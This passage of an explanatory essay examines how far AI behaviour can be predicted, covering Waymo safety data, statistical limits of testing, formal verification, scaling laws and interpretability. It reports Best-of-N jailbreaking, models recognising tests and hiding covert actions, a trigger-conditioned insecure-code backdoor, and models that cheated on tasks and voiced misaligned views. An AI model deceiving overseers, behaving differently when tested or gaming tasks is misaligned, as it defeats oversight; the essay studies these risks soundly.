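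Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes the following crash rates per million miles. The 95% intervals in the last column are calculated from the crash counts, treating the human rates as exact.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
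|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85) |

The top row is based on only three crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is large enough to support a firm conclusion.

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on ordinary streets in the same areas, including people who are drunk, tired or in old cars. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and raises the injury figures for human drivers because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that a new car full of expensive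 sensors would be safer than the average car through automatic braking alone. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on current traffic, and that nobody has mileage figures for sober and attentive drivers only.

An independent check gave a similar result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, than human drivers. The reduction was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers'. The institute could not make this comparison for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

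None of this settles RAND's question about deaths. At the American average, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the distance Waymo drove. That distance is slightly less than the 275 million miles needed, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The fleet's low number of serious injuries makes it reasonable to expect fewer deaths, but that is an inference from how crashes work rather than a count of deaths.

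### When use differs from the test

The 3/n rule holds only if the tests are a fair sample of later use. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and Waymo's published comparison has an obvious one because it excludes freeways. In November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that three of them had driven into a construction zone, and that another had tried the next day to get round police cars holding back traffic. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) on AutoSpies (a car enthusiasts' page and a fairly weak source), Waymo told regulators of 11 incidents with closed freeway lanes in about six weeks, none of which caused a collision. The city record, though accurate, could not show how the cars would handle a closed freeway lane.

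Chatbot developers have the same problem and fewer ways to anticipate it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Even a small gap in the tests can hide many failures. Suppose that one use in a thousand is of a kind the testers never tried, and the system fails in a tenth of those. At a billion uses a day, it would fail 100,000 times a day, even though a million tests without a failure had seemed to rule out more than 3,000 daily failures.

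Attackers look for such gaps on purpose. If the failure rate is exactly 3/n, an attacker who makes n attempts, as many as the tester did, has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), John Hughes and colleagues randomly altered the spelling and capitalisation of harmful requests that a model would normally refuse. When they tried up to 10,000 versions of each request, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with at least one version of 89 per cent of the requests. Later models are harder to break. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the time its experts needed to find a general way round certain safeguards had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. It still found a general way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The time an expert needs is more informative here than a failure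 rate, because attackers do not pick prompts at random.

### When failures come together

The rule also assumes that each test is a separate trial. Testers of language models often write a few hundred prompts and use a computer to generate variants of them. If all the variants of a prompt pass or fail together, a million tests based on 200 prompts count as only 200 trials. The limit is then 1.5 per cent, which at a billion uses a day allows up to 15 million failures a day.

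Failures in use can also happen at the same time, since every copy of a model has the same weights. An average of 3,000 failures a day could mean 3,000 every day, or none for a year and then more than a million in one afternoon when a new kind of prompt becomes popular. The second pattern is much more dangerous if the harm adds up, and the 3/n limit does not rule it out.

Developers also cannot add a second system and multiply the two failure rates, the way engineers do with aircraft engines. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Running several versions together made failures rarer, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so a program is more likely to fail on an input that another has failed on. Two language models trained on much the same text probably share even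 more of their weaknesses.

### When the system recognises the test

A machine can pass every test and still fail in use if it behaves differently during tests. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an emissions test. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers programmed the cars to do this, but a language model may learn to do something similar in training, since its training text contains many descriptions of AI tests.

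In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about written rules against covert actions. These actions include secretly withholding or distorting information that a user needs. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

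Some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement probably came from the models recognising the test. In their written reasoning, they often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and they did so more often after the training. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to state that this was a test, and more common when they removed such remarks. The headline figures therefore don't show how much of the improvement would remain in ordinary use.

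Later measurements were no more comforting. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the same month, found that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of conversations in one automated set of evaluations. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had briefly examined Claude Opus 4.6 and seen no serious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without many more experiments.

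Counting such remarks is a crude measure, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or suspect one when a real user is asking. A model that recognises tests may also behave just as well when it believes the situation is real. But if recognising a test changes its behaviour, more tests of the same kind will only measure more precisely how it behaves when tested. Testers then have to make the tests indistinguishable from real use, observe real use, or examine the model's internals to find out why it behaves as it does.

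### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from each prompt than whether the model passed or failed. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer, even if the chance is one in a billion and they never see it happen. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to estimate how likely the worst prompt in a set far larger than anyone has tested would be to produce a harmful answer. For broader behaviours that can be worded in many ways, they estimate the probability by running a prompt many times.

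The researchers extrapolate the upper end of the distribution, much as hydrologists use a century of records to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years. If the probability of the harmful answer to a prompt is written as e^−x, a smaller x means a more dangerous prompt. For the most dangerous prompts, plotting the share with an exponent below x against x on logarithmic scales gives close to a straight line. The researchers fit this line to the worst few prompts in their sample and extend it.

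The danger can rise quickly as prompts get rarer. Suppose, as an invented example, that in a sample of 1,000 prompts, one in ten has a probability above e^−40 and the worst has a probability of about e^−20, or two in a billion. The exponent has halved for a prompt that is a hundred times rarer. If this pattern continues, one prompt in 100,000 will have a probability of e^−10, or about one in 22,000, and one in ten million will have a probability of e^−5, or about one in 150. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

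Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger samples, for behaviours that included helping to make dangerous chemicals and choosing actions that would give the model more power. With up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had used for the fit, the actual risk was usually within a factor of ten of the forecast. The forecasts are coarse, but far more informative than 3/n, which gives only an upper limit. The last step of the invented example, from 1,000 prompts to ten million, is a ten-thousand-fold increase, which is larger than any they checked.

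The method also assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the sample and that the line stays straight. Mathematics gives a reason to expect regular behaviour in the extremes of many distributions, but a given sample may not reach far enough for this to hold. If a new kind of prompt triggers behaviour that nothing in the sample indicated, the line will miss it. If the model behaves differently because it detects a test, the researchers will extrapolate from the wrong probabilities.

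### What a theory adds to a test

An inspector may test a boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The stress in the metal rises in proportion to the pressure, so a boiler that passes should also hold at every lower pressure while the metal stays sound. This theory of stress gives the inspector a reason to think the tested case represents the untested ones. People trust Worden's pocket calculator after a few sums for the same reason.

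Such a reason is seldom available for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that programs fail on particular combinations of events, not because some measurable stress has become too great. In an example from May 2026 described by AutoSpies, a Waymo car stopped when a police officer signalled it to, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and then rolled forward into a collision. There is no scale of difficulty on which passing a harder test would have shown that the car could handle this scene.

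Random sampling can replace a theory if future cases come from the same population as the sample. That is why a drug trial can be convincing without a known mechanism, and why Waymo's city record is good evidence about next month's city driving with the same software. But developers cannot sample the prompts people will write next year, or a situation in which an AI system has powers it has never had before. To rely on a test in those cases, they need some account of what produces the system's behaviour and why it will be the same in the new situation, though that account need not predict each answer.

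A good record with earlier systems is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion of a development method, and then sees it succeed n times out of n, should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the chance that the eleventh will be unsafe is still one in twelve, and that holds only if the eleventh is the same kind of system as the other ten.

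## Can a system be designed to be predictable when its kind is not?

Nobody can predict what an arbitrary computer program will do, and for most of the last century nobody could predict the shape of an arbitrary protein. But engineers can look for the few programs or proteins whose behaviour they can work out, and build only those. They then need a theory of the design they have chosen, but not of all the others of its kind.

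### Drexler's proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only after it has folded into a particular shape. In 1981 chemists could not calculate that shape from the order of the amino acids. K. Eric Drexler, then an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that engineers could still hope to design new proteins because they can choose which ones to make, whereas scientists have to explain the ones nature supplies.

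Natural selection keeps a protein that folds reliably, whether or not a chemist can predict the fold. Random mutations rarely make the fold more stable, and selection removes those that weaken it only once the protein starts to fail. Natural proteins therefore tend to be only just stable, which makes their shapes hard to calculate. A designer can instead choose amino acids that attract one another strongly and hold the intended shape together. For a chain of 1,000 amino acids, with 20 kinds available at each place, the designer has about 10^1300 sequences to choose from. If only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would still be 10^600 predictable sequences.

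By 1988 Drexler could cite alpha-4, a small protein that chemists had designed from scratch even though they still could not predict how natural proteins fold. Its stability was 22 kilocalories per mole, compared with 4 to 9 for typical natural proteins of similar size.

Baker (2019), *What has de novo protein design taught us about protein folding*, explains why this works. David Baker, a biochemist at the University of Washington who later shared a Nobel Prize for protein design, looks for a sequence whose intended shape has much lower energy than any other. His energy calculations may be wrong by 1 or 2 kilocalories per mole, but this hardly matters if the calculated gap between the intended shape and its nearest rival is 10. With a single rival shape at room temperature, there are about e^(gap/0.6) correctly folded molecules for each misfolded one. Even if the true gap is only 8, that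 is about 600,000 to one. With a calculated gap of 1, the ratio is about five to one, and an error of 2 could make the wrong shape more common.

Baker found it easier to design a new protein than to predict the effect of changing one amino acid in a natural protein, since such a change often involves an energy difference of less than 1 kilocalorie per mole. If Downer is right, aircraft makers can predict a small change more easily than a new design, because they rely on the record of earlier models. Protein designers rely on a calculation, so a large change with a large margin for error is safer for them than a small change with no margin.

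Even so, many designs failed in the laboratory. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that earlier success rates for proteins designed to bind a particular target were generally below 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, depending on the target. Drexler had promised only that designers would get useful proteins in a reasonable number of attempts, and a laboratory can safely discard thousands of failures.

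Neural networks have since removed much of the contrast that Drexler started from. AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind trained on known protein structures and released in 2021, accurately predicts many natural folds. Baker had called this problem unsolved two years earlier. According to *De novo protein design*, designers now typically use one network to propose a shape, another to find a sequence for it, and AlphaFold2 to check whether the sequence should fold as intended. In *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors*, researchers generated 20,000 to 30,000 candidate structures to bind a protein found on myeloma cells, then filtered the designs using AlphaFold2's confidence scores. Success is still uneven, and *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* reports that designs made of helices tend to work more often than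 those rich in flat sheets.

Designers therefore now choose proteins whose structures AlphaFold2 can predict, though the network itself is largely unexplained. AlphaFold2 is in effect a very large empirical regularity, and people can rely on it because researchers keep checking its predictions by experiment.

Training an AI system is more like natural selection than like Drexler's engineering, because it favours weights that score well, whether or not anyone can predict what they will do. Drexler's argument is a good reason to build AI systems differently, or to look for training methods that produce predictable ones, but it gives no reason to think existing networks are predictable.

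### What Rice's theorem rules out

No general method can predict the behaviour of every program. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Henry Gordon Rice generalised this result in 1951 to yes-or-no questions about what a program computes, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If the answer to such a question is yes for some programs and no for others, no single procedure can answer it correctly for all programs.

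*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this kind of argument to harm. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T, one could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so the checker would also solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, could run any program. They conclude that no procedure can always decide correctly whether to let it act.

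The title of Alfonseca and colleagues' paper overstates what they prove. They concede that an approximate checker might have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. They also note that nobody has formal guarantees of absolute safety for the smartphone programs people use every day.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs. One program might write a secret into its memory, erase it and then give an innocent answer. Another could give the same answers without ever storing the secret. Anyone watching the memory could learn the secret from the first program, so containment depends on more than a program's answers, and Rice's theorem does not settle whether it can be checked. But Fox does not prove that a containment checker is possible, and parts of his argument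 are conjectures. His objection also does not seem to affect the direct argument from Turing's problem, because as long as running T is harmless in itself, the program built around it does harm exactly when T stops.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives a simpler answer. Engineers never have to check every program. They can prove things about one particular program, just as mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. A checker may also answer "don't know". If it approves only the programs it can prove safe, it will reject many harmless ones, but every approval can still be correct despite Turing's result.

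CSER also argues that an intelligent machine does not have to be able to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people act for reasons, and engineers could design an AI system not to run arbitrary code. Many developers have not adopted this restriction and sell AI agents that write and run their own code.

Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on cases where this answer does not work. Russell put people's chances of controlling a highly intelligent machine that arrived as if from outer space at roughly zero. He thought the chances were much the same for AI systems made by methods that guarantee nobody will understand them.

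### Building from proved parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose that developers build systems from a few simple components instead of using arbitrary systems. Developers would prove that each component has the property they want and combine the components only in ways that preserve it. Every system they built would then have the property.

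A system can be designed so that it always stops. One pass through a typical neural network takes a fixed number of simple operations, so it always ends, and so does a finite chain of such networks. If the input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output. This makes alignment decidable, but the check would be hopelessly slow. An input of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of ordinary text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

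Melo and colleagues therefore suggest adding a second program, a judge, that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. Nobody then has to predict what the network will produce. But an agent feeds the network's outputs back to it in a loop that may never stop, and the judge examines only one output at a time. To guarantee that the loop ends, Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the system into a fixed final state after a set number of steps.

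They admit that this makes it possible in principle to decide whether a system is aligned, but does not make it aligned. Most of the difficulty has moved to the judge, which would have to predict what the reader will do with an email before approving it. The harm may also come from ten emails that are each innocent. Many safety properties do not combine as neatly as stopping does, just as two medicines that are each safe can be dangerous together.

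### What the seL4 proof covers

Engineers have already done proofs of this kind for ordinary software on a useful scale. The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, the kernel, or innermost part, of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which parts of memory and which devices. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives seL4's size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

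In 2009 an Australian team completed a proof that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires for every possible input. The proof took some 200,000 lines, according to *Context-Free Language Theory Formalization* (2015), and a computer program checked each step. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, and an attacker cannot take it over through common programming mistakes such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

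The engineers designed the seL4 kernel with the proof in mind. *OpenBSD formal driver verification with SeL4* (2023) describes how the kernel checks that it can carry out a request before changing anything, so that a request it has accepted cannot fail halfway. The proof covers the kernel and does not predict what the programs running on it will do, but the kernel limits what those programs can reach. In a trial for the American defence research agency DARPA, security experts started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's software, and seL4 kept them from interfering with the flight controls.

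*Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) puts the effort at about 12 person-years and the cost at $350 a line, or roughly $3 million in total. The operating systems survey gives 22 person-years, apparently because it also counts work on general tools. The effort grows roughly with the square of the size of the specification. At that rate, a specification ten times as large would take about 1,200 person-years, while ten separate ones of the original size would take 120. This is a strong reason to build large systems from small modules with simple connections, provided the engineers can verify each module separately.

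Changing a verified system also takes a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that updating the proof after adding one feature to seL4 took about a person-year. A developer who retrained a verified AI model would have to redo at least part of the proof each time.

The original proof also assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, were correct. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let a program work out another program's secrets from differences in a processor's timing. The seL4 proof did not cover timing, so it was still valid but gave no protection against these attacks.

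### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending such proofs from a kernel to an AI system's effects on the world. They would combine a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It is separate from anything the AI system has learned, and people should be able to read it. The specification states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, the verifier must prove that the system meets the specification or calculate an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

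A heated house shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network that nobody understands sets the power of a furnace, up to 6,000 watts. A separate switch checks the room once a minute and turns the furnace off if the temperature is 24 degrees or more. In the world model, warming the house by one degree takes at least 10 million joules, heat flows from warm places to cold ones, and the air outside never gets above 24 degrees. The specification requires the room to stay below 24.1 degrees.

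In one minute the furnace can supply at most 360,000 joules, which warms the house by at most 0.036 degrees. If the room is below 24 degrees at one check, it cannot be above 24.036 at the next. The switch then cuts off the heat, and the room can only cool until it is below 24 again. This proves, without a forecast of tomorrow's weather, that the house meets the specification whatever the network does. But the world model leaves out carbon monoxide from a blocked flue, and the specification covers only temperature, so the family could die of carbon monoxide poisoning in a house that meets the specification.

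Most of what people want from AI would require a far more complicated world model. To prove that an answer about virology will not help cause an epidemic, a verifier would need a model of viruses, laboratories and the intentions of the person asking. In a 2024 LessWrong essay, Andrew Dickson doubted that anyone could model the physical world well enough for strong proofs of this kind. If he is right, the scheme would avoid the need for a theory of the network but would require a theory of the world, which is also missing.

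Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the world model can leave out details that do not affect safety, and can allow for many possibilities instead of giving exact forecasts, as the model of the house allows any outdoor temperature up to 24 degrees. AI systems could help write it, and people would check the result. In related designs, the operator also watches for observations that contradict the world model and, on finding one, switches to a simpler, safer controller.

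This is a good answer for jobs like running a furnace or a factory, where cautious limits still leave room for useful work. It is much less convincing for a general adviser, since a model cautious enough to be reliable might rule out almost every answer. The backup controller also helps only if the contradiction appears before the damage. At Castle Bravo, the explosion itself contradicted the designers' model of the bomb, and a flawless proof from that model would not have prevented it. The formula of Ord and colleagues implies that even a valid proof leaves the risk that the world model or the specification is wrong.

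Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has paid for much of the work on this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led. The agency had planned to fund a new organisation to develop the machine learning. It dropped that plan in 2025 because it expected ordinary AI to become good enough at mathematics and programming. It turned instead to building better tools for writing models and checking proofs.

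Scale was still the main obstacle to formal methods in 2026, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, which lists the size of proofs, the limits of automated checking, the tools and the size of the teams. AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce the work of verification, but they would not make a world model more accurate. No developer appears to have published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI model.

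### Predicting a win without the moves

People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. If one chess player is rated 800 points above another, the standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or 0.99 points per game, so a spectator can be almost sure who will win. But if the spectator has an even chance of guessing each of the winner's moves, the chance of getting 40 in a row right is one in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make this point, and adds that someone who could always predict a champion's moves would play at least as well as the champion.

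Protein designers do something similar. Baker's method is based only on the protein's final shape, not on how the chain folds into it. This usually works because the energy falls towards that shape from most directions, as the sides of a bowl slope towards the bottom. But some natural proteins have evolved high energy barriers along the way, so their final shape can depend on the path the chain takes.

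The spectator at the chess match also has to know what the stronger player wants. If that player is trying to let a child win, her skill makes it almost certain that she will lose. Developers know what they rewarded an AI system for in training, but it may have learned to pursue a different goal that earned the same rewards. The more capable the system is, the more confident they can be that it will achieve its goal, but this is reassuring only if they know what the goal is and share it.

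Knowing a system's goal lets us predict only the outcomes the goal covers. We may be able to predict that a chess champion will win, but not how many pieces she will sacrifice. Lost pieces don't matter once the game is won, but outside a game, what is sacrificed for a goal can matter a great deal. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory programmed to maximize output may bankrupt its owner by making more bottles than he can sell.

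Past behaviour is also an unreliable guide to a player's goal if the player has a reason to hide it. A chess hustler may lose several games for small stakes and start winning when the stakes go up. Someone who had watched only the early games would bet on the wrong player, even with an accurate record of every move.

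## What can be predicted today about AI systems made by training?

Before a large training run starts, developers can often forecast the finished model's loss to within 1 per cent. They forecast its score on a particular test much less accurately, and nobody can reliably forecast how training on one kind of task will change a model's behaviour on others.

### How a scaling law works

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or fragment of text, that could come next. If it gives probability p to the token that does come next, its error on that token is −ln p. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text. A model that gave the right token a one in ten chance every time would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

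In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, and found that a simple formula fitted their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because even a perfect reader cannot always guess the next word. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

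For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54, or 2.58. If a developer makes both the model and the data 70 times larger, which takes about 4,900 times as much computation, the model term shrinks by a factor of 70^0.34, or 4.2, and the data term by 70^0.28, or 3.3. The predicted loss is then 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. The typical probability of the right token rises from about one in 13 to one in 7. The developer can calculate this without training the large model.

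The formula is only a fitted curve. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed Hoffmann's data and got different constants, including 1.82 for E. The two versions give results within about 2 per cent of each other for both models above, but different values for the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. A theory that explained the constants would settle this, but Simon and colleagues point out that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents from the data and the architecture. They also say the law holds only within a family of similar architectures.

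OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2023. According to its technical report on GPT-4, it fitted a similar curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss soon after the large run began. Marin, an open project that trains language models, later registered a forecast in advance for the largest model in its Delphi series, which has 25 billion weights. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and needed a three-hundredth of the computation.

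The method also works on data other than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies it to networks trained on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The researchers fitted the law to small networks and used it to predict the losses of five others, trained with up to 113 times as much computation as the largest network in the fit. The largest error was 0.66 per cent.

### From loss to abilities

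Users care about what a model can do, which depends only loosely on its loss. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model must get every one right. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand. At 80 per cent per step it solves 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it solves 60 per cent. A developer who had seen only the scores near zero would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from, even though the model was improving steadily at the individual steps.

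In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the rest, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, went up and down, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in the experimental set-up could also change the trend. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a predictable trend in another's, although both groups trained on the same kind of text. The groups used different architectures and offered different numbers of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects, and they acknowledge that better techniques may make it routine to forecast performance on specific tasks.

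Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they found that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law for models with up to 17 billion weights. This makes sense for the ten-step problem, where the logarithm of the final score is ten times the logarithm of the score per step, so it changes steadily even while the score itself is close to zero. They also found that predicting the score directly from the amount of training works better than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the errors of the two stages add up. These results are compatible with Lourie's, since the law assumes a fixed ratio of tokens to weights and the tests are a narrower sample than Lourie's 46.

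Taking logarithms does not help when small models solve no problems. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models part of the answer as a hint. They show a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. A weak model then gets some problems right, and its accuracy rises smoothly as the hint gets larger. In their formula, accuracy depends on β₁C + β₂H, where C is the logarithm of the computation used in training and H is the size of the hint. A bigger hint therefore has much the same effect as more training. By measuring small models with many sizes of hint, they can predict how a large model will do without a hint.

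They tested this on the same 25-billion-weight Delphi model, which solves 25.9 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary scaling law, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its computation, predicted about 13 per cent, half the actual score, even though Marin had forecast the model's loss almost perfectly. With hints from a stronger model, the forecast was within 3 percentage points. Across several families of models and three tests, simpler hints and this method together cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

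This is a considerable improvement, though the large models already existed when van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts. They hope safety teams will use such laws to anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous abilities. The teams will need a test with known answers for each ability, so they can only forecast abilities they have already thought of.

Other researchers have trained a network to make the forecasts instead of using a formula. The network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts a model's later accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier scores and losses, with an average error of 1.99 per cent, against 3.56 per cent for a standard formula. It also works on kinds of model it was not trained on. Developers who used it to forecast an unexplained model would be relying on a network that is itself unexplained, as protein designers do when they use AlphaFold2.

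### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes a change in behaviour that no scaling law had predicted. They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, and trained it further on 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. None of the examples concerned ethics, politics or the future of humanity.

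The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and suggested dangerous remedies for boredom. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers had picked those eight questions partly because the answers were striking. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. In an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the rate on the selected questions was about 5 per cent.

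They also trained models on variations of the examples. Training on secure code did not have the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the code alone could not have been the cause. In another variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the prompt. With the marker, about half of its answers to the selected questions were misaligned. Without it, fewer than one in a thousand were, so a tester who did not know the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

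Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked them to rate how surprising each would be. They rated the real results very surprising, so specialists, and not only the public, had failed to predict them.

### What interpretability adds

Interpretability is the study of a trained model's internals. Its best-known tool for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity inside a model as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers look at which texts activate each feature to guess what that feature represents.

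Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used this tool in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025). They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad examples, and found several features that had become more active. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was normally active on text that quoted morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model improved the model's behaviour. Training a misaligned model on about 120 examples of good code was enough to realign it.

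This suggests a simple explanation. The model had already learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Further training on bad code makes the model more likely to write it, and strengthening a malicious character the model can already imitate is an easy way to do that. The model then answers other questions in that character too. Training on insecure code written for a class has no such effect, because a teacher who writes it does not have to be malicious.

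The explanation also fits an experiment that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks then misbehaved in unrelated situations. When the researchers repeated the training and told the model that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

So a partial theory helped people control the problem, even though they found it after the surprise. Such a theory may also give some warning. In OpenAI's experiments, the feature became more active when as little as 5 per cent of the new training data was bad, too little for the usual tests to show any misalignment. But the researchers knew which feature to watch because they already had misaligned models to compare.

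In *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list reasons for caution about such findings. Sparse autoencoders with different random starting points can find different features in the same model. They can also find plausible-looking features in an untrained network. Most studies of internal mechanisms cover a single model, and while the broad mechanism often reappears in other models, the parts that carry it out vary. An explanation may also look convincing only because researchers checked it on the same kind of text that suggested it. Biderman and colleagues think an explanation should have to predict what the model will do in new conditions, including where it will fail. In the persona feature experiments, researchers changed the feature and observed the effect, which is better evidence than a label but doesn't rule out other internal causes of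 the same behaviour.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues hope for a more general theory, which they call learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that deals with motion and forces. They cite five lines of research as evidence that this theory is emerging.

Researchers can calculate exactly how some simplified networks learn. In a "deep linear" network, each layer only multiplies and adds, and under suitable conditions the network learns each pattern in the data separately. If a pattern has strength s, the amount a that the network has learned grows at a rate of roughly 2a(s − a). It stays almost flat at first, rises quickly and then levels off at s, and this rise happens much earlier for strong patterns than for weak ones. This is one way a network could acquire an ability suddenly without any change in its training.

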